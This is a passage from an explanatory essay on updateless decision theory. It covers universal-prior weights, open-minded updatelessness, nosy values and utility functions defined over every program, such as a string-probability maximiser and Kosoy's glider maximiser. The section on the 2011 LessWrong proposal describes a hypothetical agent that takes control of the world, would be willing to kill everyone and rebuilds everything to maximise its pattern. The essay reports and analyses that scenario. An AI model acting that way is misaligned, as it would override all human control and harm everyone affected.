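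Dai repeated the point in 2015 in an exchange with the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who then wrote on LessWrong as Squark. She had proposed using the universal prior to weight worlds in an updateless agent's decisions. Her formula also gives more weight to parts of a universe whose locations have short descriptions. She argued that without some penalty for remote places, Boltzmann brains would dominate the agent's utility. Dai agreed that some penalty was necessary but asked why it should be this one, which would make him care more about far-future moments whose dates happen to have short descriptions. A moment exactly 2^1000 seconds after the start of a universe takes perhaps a few dozen bits to specify, while a typical moment from the same era takes about 1,000. He thought the universal prior might only limit how much a being of finite complexity can care about each part of reality, without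 determining how much it should. He knew of no strong argument for using it as an exact measure of how much to care, apart from the lack of good alternatives.

Kosoy suggested picturing reality as a universal machine running on random bits. Simple universes, and the easily located parts of them, would then appear more often in its output. Dai replied that the proposal would make more sense if reality were like that, but one would still have to know which universal machine it was.

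The choice of machine can matter a great deal. Matolcsi points out that a very short program on some contrived machine describes the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. Changing the machine alters description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, so predictions made with different machines converge as evidence accumulates. But Matolcsi has to decide whether to open the door with the evidence he has. Kosoy also said that the differences become negligible for agents with a lot of evidence, but another participant objected that evidence can correct a probability but not a utility. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent also weighs a world that its observations have ruled out, and no amount of evidence will remove the difference between the weights that two machines assign to that world.

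Kosoy answered by treating the choice of machine as part of the agent's values. Only the product of weight and utility affects a decision, so one can describe a change of machine as a change in the utility function. This removes the need to find the correct machine, but it makes the prior as arbitrary as the preferences.

They also disagreed about worlds that no program can compute. The universal prior gives these no weight, although Level IV includes them. Dai wanted them on the list and suggested replacing the universal machine with a more powerful one that can consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can. That would add some of the missing structures, but he didn't know how to include all of them. Kosoy thought that only computable objects exist at the fundamental level, and that a computable agent can't directly evaluate uncomputable hypotheses.

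Kosoy's test case was an alien artifact that might be a halting oracle, which can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this for every case. One can check some of the artifact's answers by looking for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the answers all match the proofs, Kosoy said, the simplest explanation is that the artifact gives whatever answer ZFC can prove. Dai supposed that the artifact also gave sensible answers where ZFC proves nothing. Kosoy would then conclude that it used a stronger theory. Dai objected that any such theory would leave some questions unanswered, while this artifact always answers, so one could eventually rule out every simple theory.

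Kosoy then offered a more general argument. An infinite sequence of answers is testable if some program can read any sequence bit by bit and output probabilities that approach 1 if the input is that sequence and 0 otherwise. Every testable sequence is computable. A halting oracle's answers aren't computable, so no program could identify them this way.

The argument limits what an agent can confirm, but an updateless agent can care about a world without first confirming that it is in it. Dai's remaining practical worry was that an agent built to assume that only computable worlds exist may be unable to reason its way out of that assumption if it is false. Kosoy replied that some loss is inevitable when people hand over control to a formal system, because human reasoning doesn't rest on a definite set of assumptions.

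Matolcsi gives up on deriving the weights from a formula. He assigns only about 0.1% of his caring to weightings based on mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to weightings based on drama, beauty, goodness and much else. One of these might give a weight of 1/2 to the most dramatic world, 1/4 to the next, and so on. The convergence of expected utility is less of a worry because he caps the value available under each weighting.

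Matolcsi argues that such an agent wouldn't behave very strangely, despite how it sounds. He sees a world that seems to follow simple laws. His actions here could help the most dramatic worlds only by some roundabout route, such as a deity in one of them taking an interest in people from simple-looking worlds. He gives such routes a weight of 0.1%, then divides by four because they are so contrived. He can therefore act on about 0.025% of his caring through these routes, compared with 0.1% through simplicity, which makes them roughly 20% of his influence and simplicity 80%. He halves the 20% because he seems to live at an important time for worlds like this one, then reduces it to 1% because he has so little idea what would help the dramatic worlds.

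Matolcsi admits that he made these numbers up, and the result is sensitive to them. If he gave the roundabout routes 10% instead of 0.1%, they would account for about 96% of his influence before the last two reductions. But the calculation shows how an agent could act mostly as if the world were simple without caring mostly about simplicity. As with Dai's urn, the weights stay the same, and the observations determine which of the weighted worlds the agent's choice can affect.

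Another reason Matolcsi avoids a formula is that people could exploit it. If places with short descriptions count for more, a civilisation could increase its importance by building the largest obelisk in the universe, since "the planet with the largest obelisk" is easy to specify. He declines to care more about such a planet. He also thinks it would be cheating to adopt a simplicity prior after seeing how well physics works and then present it as a starting point. His weights are provisional, and he hopes to settle them after a long period of reflection.

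## Learning of new possibilities and values after the list is fixed

Matolcsi can call his weights provisional because nothing stops him from changing them later. Dai's agent can't treat its weights as provisional, because it uses the original list to judge every response to what it learns.

Suppose an input X makes a different list, L′, look better than the original list, L. An agent that switches to L′ will give whatever answer to X is best according to L′. That answer is part of some policy, and according to L, no policy is better than the one the agent was already going to follow. So, judged by L, switching can never help and will often do harm. The agent pays Omega only because it refuses to rewrite its list, and that refusal also stops it from correcting a list that was wrong from the start.

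How much later learning matters depends on what the agent learns. It might find out which of the listed worlds it is in, think of a world that was never on the list, or come to doubt its values.

### Finding out which listed world it is in

An agent can usually find out which listed world it is in without changing the list, as Dai's urn example showed. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, argues in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) that whether the list must change depends on what else is on it. He imagines a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward an agent if its policy elsewhere matches an ordinary updating agent's. If Lizard World's weight and the reward are large enough, the lizards, like No-mega, can make the agent refuse to pay Omega, however much evidence it has that it lives on Earth.

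Demski concludes that an agent needs a broad list to learn about many kinds of world, but that a broad list will contain strange worlds that interfere with what it does in the ordinary ones. A commenter replied that a Bayesian could have the same trouble, for instance by starting out confident that a god will reward people after death for not eating apples. Demski answered that a Bayesian's confidence in the god can fall as evidence comes in, while for an updateless agent only the starting weight counts. His answer doesn't help with a god whose existence would leave no evidence, but it identifies a real difference between the two agents.

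### Thinking of a world that was never on the list

A list of all mathematical structures would be complete, but a finite agent can reason only about the structures it has thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a new structure. They were concerned that early artificial general intelligence might commit to a strategy before considering some important possibility.

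A closed-minded agent ignores a new possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what weights it should have given at the outset to everything it is now aware of. It then follows the policy that is best by those weights, choosing among the policies that agree with what it has already done. This differs from Bayesian updating, which can never raise a weight from zero. The open-minded agent also keeps the worlds that its observations exclude, so it remains updateless with respect to its new weights.

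Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. A normal opponent swerves if Alice's policy is to dare (keep driving straight) no matter what, and dares if she would swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. She knows only of normal opponents, so she plans to dare whatever happens. Then she sees her opponent dare, and it occurs to her that there may be "crazy" opponents who always dare.

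| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent | Average if crazy has weight 1/2 | Average if crazy has weight 1/20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Give way if the opponent dares | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A closed-minded Alice dares and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what weight she should have given to crazy opponents before the game, and gives way if that weight is more than 1/10. If she decides on 1/20, she dares, even though the oncoming driver must be crazy, since a normal opponent would have foreseen her choice and swerved. An agent that updated on what it saw would give way whatever weight it started with.

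Open-mindedness can make Alice exploitable. If she will give way once she thinks of crazy opponents, a normal opponent can make her think of them by daring, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues consider a variant that revises its policy only if that doesn't make it exploitable in this way. In this game the variant always dares, so it crashes into crazy opponents however likely they were. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version because it does best on average by the weights Alice now thinks she should have had.

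In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, someone who had earlier written a post on commitment races objected that the same problem returns in another form. In a commitment race, agents hurry to bind themselves before others do, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If agents revise their starting weights when they meet unexpected behaviour, others have a reason to behave unexpectedly. For example, someone could threaten an open-minded agent, knowing that the threat will make it aware of people who carry out such threats and so lead it to give in.

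The reply was that Alice would also have given way if she had known about crazy opponents all along, so learning about them late makes her no worse off than full awareness would have. Others gain only by telling her things she would have wanted to know at the start. This is convincing if Alice can work out the weight she would have given crazy opponents earlier without being influenced by what she has just seen. In practice she has to estimate how common crazy drivers are while one seems to be driving at her, and an opponent can change her policy by pushing her estimate from 1/20 to 1/5.

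No accepted rule determines the new weights. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old weights fixed. If two worlds had weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a new one receives 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.48 and 0.32. The rule doesn't determine the new world's weight, and its treatment of the old ones is disputed. Suppose someone thinks that rain and a sprinkler are equally likely to have wet a lawn, and then learns that sprinkler bans exist. Rain should now seem more likely than the sprinkler, but reverse Bayesianism keeps the two equally likely. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of reverse Bayesianism gives the right results.

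An agent can prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that her beliefs may be incomplete. She estimates the value of a discovery that would make her abandon them, and how likely each action is to surprise her. Alice could similarly put an entry on her list for "something I haven't thought of". A commenter on the 2023 post thought this would be enough. The authors agreed that she should have such an entry and that it might prevent some rash commitments. But if the entry has a weight of 0.2, she still has to decide how much of that weight to give crazy opponents once she has thought of them, and in this game 0.05 and 0.15 lead to opposite choices.

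Mathematical discoveries are harder still. An agent might first think of a statement when it sees a proof of it, and would then have to work out how likely the statement should have seemed beforehand. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how to assign such weights, but says that every theory that needs them has this problem.

### Doubting its values

Some learning about values fits easily into a fixed standard. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds and the baker realises that he wants the rind, so they can divide the orange and both be satisfied. If the arborist had valued "a share of the orange" at 5, and now sees that this covers one share worth 8 to her and another worth 2, she can ask for the better one. London and Mohseni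 prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain from pausing to refine its values. The proof assumes that the agent's present valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have after reflection. It therefore covers agents who are working out more exactly what they already want, but not agents who suspect that they want the wrong things.

An updateless agent can represent that suspicion by listing worlds in which different values are right. In a 2018 discussion under his post *Complete Class*, Demski described a difficulty with this, the "nosy neighbors" problem, that had come up in conversation with Alex Appel. An agent might list one world where vegetarian values are right and another where meat-eating values are. Each set of values might concern only what people eat in the world where it is right, or also what they eat in the other.

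To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the agent will run a canteen. The vegetarian values are right in world V and the meat-eating values in world M, each world has a weight of one half, and the agent will be able to tell which one it is in. By the vegetarian values, a canteen that serves only vegetables is worth 10 and one that serves meat is worth 0. By the meat-eating values, serving meat is worth 6 and serving only vegetables is worth 0. The policies have these averages:

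| Policy | Each set of values counts only its own world | Each set counts both worlds equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vegetables in both worlds | 5 | 10 |
| Meat in both worlds | 3 | 6 |
| Vegetables in V, meat in M | 8 | 8 |
| Meat in V, vegetables in M | 0 | 8 |

If neither set of values is nosy, the agent serves whatever is right in the world it is in, just as if it had learned its values from observation. If both are fully nosy, it serves vegetables everywhere, even when it is certain that it is in world M, where the meat-eating values are right. If each set counts the other world at a fraction n of its own, serving vegetables in M contributes 10n and serving meat contributes 6 (each multiplied by one half), so the agent serves vegetables even in M once n is above 0.6.

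Demski suggested that nosiness might be limited because it acts like probability, in that any concern a set of values gives to other worlds is taken from its concern for its own. In the canteen example, suppose each set has a fixed amount of concern, with a share s for the other world and 1 − s for its own. In M, vegetables now contribute 10s and meat 6(1 − s), so vegetables win if s is above 0.375. The suggestion is right in the sense that an agent without nosy values that had seen evidence for M, but still gave the vegetarian values a probability of s, would do the same calculation.

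The nosy agent and the doubtful one respond differently to more evidence. At s = 0.4, both serve vegetables. A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first would reduce the doubt from 40% to about 31%, and the doubtful agent would switch to meat, by 4.2 to 3.1. The nosy agent would keep serving vegetables whatever it learned, so its nosiness acts like a belief it can never revise.

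The suggestion also needs the budget, which the right-hand column of the table doesn't have. Suppose there are ten worlds, each with its own values, and only one set is nosy. Without a budget, that set can count as much in each of the other nine worlds as the local values do. If it has to divide a fixed budget evenly among the ten worlds, it counts for a tenth as much. Dai's utility function doesn't impose a budget, so someone has to decide how to compare the scales of rival values.

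A participant in the 2018 discussion thought nosy values were irrational. Another, writing as Diffractor, pointed out that someone who learned of a universe whose inhabitants had decided that torture was good might reasonably hope for a cosmic ray to reverse the inhabitants' values. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) explains how values can be nosy even when an agent evaluates one world at a time. If mathematical truths hold in every world, each world contains facts about what happens in good models of the others, and an agent's values can depend on those facts. Demski doesn't want to give nosy values a weight of zero, because human values may well be nosy.

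A commenter on that post argued that the nosy agent makes no mistake. If neither set of values depends on which world is real, the agent has no reason to find out and should produce whatever is worth more. Demski agreed, provided the equal weights describe what the agent really wants. If they instead describe uncertainty about values that are already determined, the agent may completely disregard the true values when it could easily have served them.

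His remedy is a bargain between the rival values. The fallback is what an ordinary updating agent would do. Among the policies that leave no set of values worse off than the fallback, the agent chooses the one with the largest product of gains. In the canteen example with fully nosy values, the fallback is to serve vegetables in V and meat in M. The agent keeps to it because serving vegetables everywhere would reduce the meat-eating values' score from 6 to 0. The method has trouble if one set of values is the exact opposite of another. Neither can gain without the other losing, so the product is always zero, and the method gives no reason to prefer a policy that is better for all the other sets of values to the fallback.

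### When to fix the list

An agent that fixes its list early may leave out worlds that matter, or give too much weight to lizards or to the wrong values. If it waits until it knows more, it will have learned some facts it would have done better to ignore, such as the result of Omega's coin toss. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists a version of this as an open problem for mathematics, where it isn't clear how an agent could ignore what it has already worked out.

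Demski's 2024 essay considers a compromise in which the agent is updateless but its starting point moves forward. In week 20, for example, it might use the beliefs it held in week 10. It would then pay Omega if the coin toss was recent but stop paying once the toss was old. An imaginary critic in the essay objects that an agent that updates at all has a reason to rebuild itself as one that doesn't. Demski replied that no theorem showed that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, which strengthens the critic's case where their assumptions hold.

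In *Coherent Care*, a later essay, Demski ties the choice to uncertainty about values. An agent certain of its values would be fully updateless, while an agent that treated every fact as bearing on what it should value would update on everything. The second agent could refuse to pay Omega because it cares about the real world, whichever that turns out to be. Demski says this picture isn't fully worked out.

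A commenter on the 2024 essay objected that no compromise removes the conflict, because the agent either updates on a given fact or doesn't. Demski replied that an agent could still get some of both benefits, and the essay gives a numerical example. Omega asks for $100 five times, always about the same coin toss, and the agent starts with $500. If it pays k times, it ends with 500 − 100k dollars in the world where Omega asks and 500 + 10,000k in the other. If the agent maximises the product of these amounts, as a bargain between the two worlds, it should pay twice, since 300 × 20,500 is slightly more than 200 × 30,500. This assumes that both worlds get nothing without an agreement. If the fallback is to refuse Omega, as it would be for an updating agent, every payment leaves the asking world worse off, so the agent never pays. An agent that fixed its list before the toss and cares only about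 its average wealth would pay all five times.

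## Searching every program for a valued pattern

An agent that has to fix its list of world programs early can avoid leaving worlds out by listing every program. It then needs a standard for what is good in programs that nobody has examined. Two proposals from LessWrong describe a pattern and have the agent value it wherever it appears. The pattern is a string of bits in one proposal and an object that moves around in a toy universe in the other.

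### Making a string more probable

*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, a LessWrong post from 2011, starts from the fact that nobody knows the true physics of our world. It seems hard to detect humans, or even paperclips, in the execution history of an arbitrary physics program. The post therefore instead gives the agent the goal of making a certain string of bits more probable under the universal prior.

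The probability of a string under this prior is the total weight of the programs that print it, as *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains. If |p| is the length of program p in bits, the probability of a string A is

P(A) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs that print A.

The agent can influence P(A), even though P(A) is fixed by its definition just as π is, because some of the programs simulate a universe that contains the agent, and what they print can depend on what the agent does. Suppose a program simulates our universe up to a certain moment, reads a certain patch of matter and prints what it finds. The program's weight belongs in the sum if the agent arranges that patch to spell out A, but not otherwise. Dai's agents influence predictors through the same kind of logical consequence. No algorithm can compute P(A), so the agent has to estimate it with its mathematical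 intuition.

In the post's main example, A describes the shape of a paperclip. Someone types it into a computer, runs the agent and connects its output to the Internet. The author expects the agent to find our world among the programs, notice itself running there, and take control. It would then rebuild the world to look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. Each point of view corresponds to a program that simulates the world and reads it in a particular way, and the agent wants many such programs, especially short ones, to print A.

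The author compares this agent with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weights all computable environments by the universal prior and maximises the reward it expects to receive. Both agents would be willing to kill everyone. But AIXI treats its own computation as outside the world, so it might dig up its own processor for the silicon. The author thinks the new agent probably wouldn't do this, since it reasons about programs that contain it.

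The formula doesn't require a paperclip. A memory chip that stores A will also make some programs print A, and copying bits from a chip probably takes less code than measuring a bent wire and converting its shape into the right string. The agent might do better by storing A in a conspicuous place than by making paperclips, much as a civilisation could exploit simplicity weights by building the largest obelisk. The proposal makes the pattern easy to define in every program, but the pattern only describes a paperclip, so the agent has no reason to care about the paperclip itself.

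Maximising P(A) fits the weighted sum from Dai's design, with a utility of 1 for a program that prints A and 0 for any other. The post also describes a goal that doesn't fit: an agent could balance paperclips and staples by minimising |P(A) − P(B)|, where B is a string that describes a staple. Suppose the agent's answer determines what two programs print, each with a weight of 0.1, and all other programs contribute equally to A and B. The difference is 0.2 if both programs print A or both print B, and 0 if they print one each. What the agent wants from one program therefore depends on what the other does, as with the agent that wanted an apple in one world and an orange in the other.

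This formula can be satisfied in odd ways. A multiverse with no paperclips and no staples is perfectly balanced. If programs beyond the agent's influence give A a probability 0.05 higher than B's, the agent will make extra staples to compensate.

### Finding the string in physics

A commenter objected that a quantum description of the particles in a memory chip looks nothing like the string the chip stores. The reply was that a relatively short program converts one into the other. The commenter suspected instead that the instructions for finding and interpreting the memory would often be longer than descriptions of the universe and the string put together. As a test, the commenter suggested Golly, a program that simulates simple grid worlds and comes with a working computer built inside one of them. Anyone who disagreed could run that computer for a while and then try to read its memory from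 the raw data.

This experiment would mostly show that the reading routine is hard to find. The routine could still be short, since someone who knew how the builder had laid out the memory might write it in a few lines. But specifying a location also takes bits, about 266 of them to single out one atom among the roughly 10^80 in the observable universe. If A has only 50 bits, the commenter is clearly right, and nearly all of P(A) comes from programs that print A directly. If A is a detailed scan of a paperclip, the commenter may or may not be right.

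Even where the commenter is right, an agent that cares only about P(A) will behave the same. Programs that print A directly do so whatever the agent answers, so they can't change which answer is best. The agent would try to increase even a contribution of 2^−1000 if that was all it could affect. The information needed to locate the string matters more when the agent has other goals, or when it has to balance P(A) against P(B) and can't offset an existing difference.

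The post calls the idea scary because well-meaning people might be tempted to use it. They could work out which computational descriptions of the human brain correspond to happiness and have an agent make those more probable. The post concedes that this might work, and might even be better than an AI with no regard for people, but says many human values would be lost. It asks anyone who invents a powerful mathematical intuition not to build such an agent.

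### The glider maximiser

Kosoy's exchange with Dai about the universal prior took place in the comments on her 2015 post *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. In the post, she looks for a pattern with more structure than a string. She starts with an agent whose goal makes sense in only one toy universe and extends that goal to every program.

The toy universe is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and dies otherwise. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

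Kosoy's agent lives inside the grid and wants there to be gliders. Let V be the region of space and time that it can influence. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so V gets wider as time goes on. Put into symbols, Kosoy's description of the agent's utility for a history h of V comes to

U(h) = Σ β^t · g_t(h),

where g_t(h) is the number of gliders in V at step t, β is a constant between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over all steps. If β is 0.9, a glider at step 10 counts for about 0.35. The number of gliders can grow roughly as the square of t, but β^t eventually shrinks much faster, so the total stays finite.

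This function can't be applied to a universe without cells. Kosoy wants an agent that looks for places where the physical universe contains a Game of Life, rather than assuming it lives in one. She represents every possible universe as an infinite sequence of bits, x, weighted by the universal prior. She fixes an encoding f that pairs each history of V with exactly one bit sequence. A history can be any arrangement of live and dead cells over time, even one that breaks Conway's rules. Applying the inverse of f to x therefore always gives a history of the grid, although for most sequences it will be meaningless flicker.

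The extended utility function rewards gliders among the cells that obey the rules and penalises the cells that don't. Reconstructed from Kosoy's account in words, it is

U*(x) = Σ β^t · (g_t − γ · v_t).

Here g_t is the number of gliders at step t in the part of the decoded history that obeys the rules, v_t is the number of cells that break the rules at that step, and γ is a positive constant. The agent chooses the policy that it expects to give the highest average of U* over all sequences.

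The penalty lets the agent cope with imperfect copies of its home universe. Suppose a computer is running the Game of Life with three gliders, and a cosmic ray flips a cell elsewhere on the grid. If γ is 0.1, that step is worth 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 before the discount, so one fault barely lowers the score. An empty grid scores 0, because a dead cell with no live neighbours is supposed to stay dead. Random flicker scores below 0.

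The original goal doesn't determine γ, since no cell ever broke a rule in the agent's home universe. Whoever extends the goal to new worlds has to choose how to treat faulty cells. If the agent can have either ten gliders with 200 faulty cells or five gliders with none, it should take the ten only if γ is below 0.025. Kosoy had earlier considered other treatments, such as ignoring the faulty cells or scoring the boundary around them.

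### How the search works

A reader asked whether such a function could recognise a Game of Life running on an ordinary computer. Kosoy answered that the list already includes a program that extracts the game. Let P be a program that prints a description of our universe, and let R be a routine that picks out the simulated cells from that description and prints them in the order that f expects. P followed by R is itself a program, so it is on the list, and f turns its output into a history with gliders in it. Kosoy expected R to be fairly short, because the computer stores the cells in a natural way, so the combined program should have a significant weight.

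A sufficiently contrived routine could also find gliders in the jostling of air molecules. Kosoy notes the resemblance to "dust theory", the novelist Greg Egan's idea that any pattern can be found in any scatter of events under the right interpretation. Her construction includes all these interpretations but gives longer ones less weight. A routine that finds gliders in air has to contain most of the pattern itself, so it is very long, and its output depends very little on the agent.

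Another commenter argued that this only moves the difficulty elsewhere. Either f has to recognise high-level objects in physics, or the universal prior has to give more weight to programs that describe the world at the level of cells as well as particles, when it will probably give more weight to those that describe only the particles. Kosoy replied that the commenter was treating x as a series of observations for the programs to explain. In her approach, x has no fixed relation to any particular description of the physical universe. The programs that matter for a decision are those that print the universe in a form suited to f and whose output depends on what the agent does. This is a good answer about how the goal is defined, but an agent with limited time would still have to discover R, or something like it, before it could tell which of its actions produce gliders.

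The search also weakens the discount on later gliders. With β at 0.9, a glider at step one million has a discount factor of about 10^−45,757. But the list also contains a program that runs the same universe and prints nothing for the first million steps, then starts printing. If the instruction to skip those steps takes 30 bits, the later gliders get about a billionth of their full value from this program. Kosoy concludes that an agent whose utility function gives little importance to the distant future would still care a lot about it. Dai asks why only the output should count, when the program has to compute the skipped steps too.

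Kosoy requires the utility function to be bounded, because otherwise the average over all programs would almost always be infinite. Adding 100 bits to a program divides its weight by about 10^30, but those bits can easily specify a number with thousands of digits, and the program could produce that many gliders. A commenter doubted that human utility is bounded, given that some possible people live forever. Kosoy suggested valuing T years of life at 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a constant, and endless life at 2, which makes endless life better than any finite lifespan by a finite amount. She also asks that utility functions behave well in the limit, to avoid the procrastination paradox, in which an agent keeps putting off a task because it could always do it later.

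### Changing the encoding

Kosoy picks f without giving a reason, but she argues that the choice affects the agent's behaviour only marginally. In the comments, she compares three encodings that go through the cells in the same order. In the first, 1 means alive and 0 means dead. The second reverses this. In the third, a cell is alive if the sequence up to that point contains an odd number of 1s. Four cells that are dead, alive, alive and dead are therefore encoded as 0110, 1001 and 0101, respectively.

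A short routine converts any of these encodings into any other. Adding it to a program that prints a history in one encoding gives a program that prints the same history in another. If the routine is K bits long, the new program is about K bits longer, so the history keeps at least about 2^−K of its weight. The same holds in reverse, so changing the encoding multiplies or divides a weight by at most about 2^K, which is about a million for a 20-bit routine. In her follow-up post, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (2015), Kosoy uses conversions like these to connect a theory of physics with a utility function written in a different encoding.

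A commenter found the bound plausible but thought 2^K was a pretty large factor. Kosoy compared it to the effect of changing the universal machine, an effect that evidence makes negligible. The commenter replied that this argument works only for prediction, where the factor causes at most K errors.

The limit of K errors can be explained with a predictor that divides a total weight of 1 among deterministic programs and always predicts the next bit with more weight behind it. Each mistake refutes programs that held at least half of the remaining weight, so after m mistakes at most 2^−m is left. The true program is never refuted, so if it started with a weight of 2^−K, the predictor can make at most K mistakes. Dividing the true program's weight by a million raises this limit by only about 20. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe the corresponding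 result for the universal prior, where changing the machine alters the error bound only by a constant.

If a weight expresses how much the agent cares about a world, nothing comparable limits the damage from a poor encoding. An encoding might make one world with gliders count a million times more than another that is just as full of them, and no observation would be evidence against that weighting.

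### Contrived encodings

The commenter then looked for an encoding that would cause a serious problem, and suggested that f might be designed so that gliders appear only if the universe has some silly property. Kosoy pointed out that f pairs histories and sequences one to one, so it can't create or destroy information, and some programs will produce gliders whatever f is. The commenter accepted this but thought the agent would end up caring only about universes with the silly property.

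The commenter next suggested an encoding that makes the agent respond to a certain input with a silly action. The input leaves many possible worlds open, and in some of them the silly action does produce more gliders, so the encoding only has to give those worlds more weight. Suppose a red lamp lights up in two kinds of world, with relative weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In the common kind, the left button produces ten gliders and the right button none, and in the rare kind it's the reverse. The agent presses the left button. If a different encoding shortens the programs for the rare worlds by eight bits, their relative weight rises by a factor of 256, to 25.6, and the agent presses the right button, even though it still counts gliders the same way. The commenter thought that describing such an encoding would take little more than describing the silly behaviour itself.

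Kosoy agreed that the encoding could do this. She said the dependence on the encoding was only as strong as the universal prior's dependence on the choice of machine, because a machine that made the agent behave this way would need a description of about the same length.

That comparison isn't very reassuring, since the choice of machine can drastically affect an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter show how to make AIXI follow any computable policy, as long as it expects the policy to bring some minimum reward. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. They mix this environment, with weight 1/2, with an ordinary universal prior, with weight ε/2. The result is itself a universal prior, which they call a dogmatic prior.

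While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so the evidence never shifts weight from one to the other. The punishing environment keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight. If the highest possible reward is 1, departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε set to 0.01, the agent won't depart from any policy that it expects to earn more than 0.01. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the policy correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence. The agent still follows it, though it earns a third of the available reward, less than random guessing would earn.

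The conversions between the two machines can still be short. If ε is 0.01, a program for the ordinary machine needs about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Converting the other way adds roughly the description length of the policy, which may be very simple. A modest K therefore allows a complete change in behaviour. AIXI updates on its observations, but an updateless agent with the same prior and rewards would choose the same policy, because here what happens in one environment doesn't depend on what the agent would do in another.

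Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends exploration as a remedy for bad priors. This helps if the prior contains a false belief, because an agent that departs from the policy once and isn't punished gets evidence against that belief. Exploring doesn't help an updateless agent that cares most about the worlds where punishment follows, since it would still do badly in those worlds.

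Kosoy's bound of 2^K also limits only the effect of replacing f with a given alternative, and K can be arbitrarily large if any encoding is allowed. Similarly, Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if two machines are fixed in advance, the description lengths they give, averaged per bit, converge as the data gets longer. But if the data is fixed first, machines can be chosen to make the description lengths differ by any amount. The appeal to evidence has a weakness even for prediction. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), any agent that someone could build would have to use a computable approximation to the universal prior, and no such approximation behaves the same way in the long run.

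One could exclude contrived encodings if there were a standard for natural ones. Allowing only encodings with a short conversion to some reference encoding just moves the choice to the reference, as Leike and Hutter say of the same suggestion for machines. They describe one attempt to avoid a reference by weighting machines according to how briefly other machines can simulate them, but the calculation has no stable solution. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives what it calls a partial answer, a condition that any especially suitable class of machines would have to meet.

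Kosoy holds that the universal machine is as much a matter of preference as the utility function. This position is consistent, and it would make a contrived encoding a strange set of values instead of an error. But it fits poorly with the claim that the choice of f has only a marginal effect, because someone who wants a glider maximiser that behaves sensibly would have to choose f as carefully as they define a glider.

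### From gliders to people

Kosoy meant the glider maximiser as a model for human values. She suggests that human preferences are based on concepts from an "innate" model of reality, which is either genetic or acquired in early childhood. This model describes the world mostly in terms of people, their emotions and their interactions, and might also include things such as wild nature. A utility function that described human preferences well would probably resemble the one for gliders, with the innate model in place of the Game of Life. The agent would then care about anything that a short routine can translate into an innate concept. Kosoy's examples are biological humans and whole brain emulations.

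The proposal has an advantage when physics turns out to be different from what anyone expected. On Kosoy's approach, the 1780s machine built to keep caloric in a house would have a goal defined by a model of a fluid that flows from hot places to cold ones and that nothing can create or destroy. A short routine that reads thermal energy as the amount of fluid would find this model in a heated house, so the machine would go on keeping the house warm. When someone rubbed their hands together, fluid would seem to appear from nowhere, and the machine would count this as a fault.

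The same feature could cause trouble with people, whose intuitive ideas about the world are often wrong. For example, many people expect a ball whirled on a string to fly off along a curve when the string breaks, but it goes straight. If that expectation were part of the innate model and the agent penalised every violation, it would have a reason to stop balls from flying straight. The designer would have to separate the parts of the model that people value from the parts that are only mistaken beliefs. The Game of Life example avoided this problem because its agent was assumed to want the rules obeyed. It was also easier to specify, since Conway's rules fit into two sentences and nobody has written down the innate model.

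In a later exchange, Demski questioned whether human values belong to any one model. People switch between descriptions of the world that share hardly any objects. An economist might talk about individuals, their utilities and rates of exchange, while a hippie talks about good and bad energy and being on the same wavelength. Demski thought combining the values in two such descriptions would take philosophical work, and saw no reason to assume this work would ever be finished.

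Kosoy thought it was clear that her values concern a model of what a person is, with many adjustable parameters and perhaps a fuzzy boundary, though she didn't claim that anyone could write it out. She also thought that humans are only partly coherent, and that one should treat their preferences as changing over time in ways an AI would have to learn. If so, putting a single innate model into the glider formula would capture a person's values at only one moment. The formula would also need to specify which later changes to follow.

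## Using a physical theory to narrow the list

An agent that searches every program for gliders or people makes no use of physics. People learn how their universe works and plan within that theory, and one would expect a capable agent to do the same. In *The Role of Physics in UDT: Part I*, which she posted as Squark in February 2015, Kosoy asked how an updateless agent could do this. Such an agent can't simply delete the universes its theory rules out. Kosoy instead uses the theory to approximate a calculation over all universes, which no agent could carry out in full.

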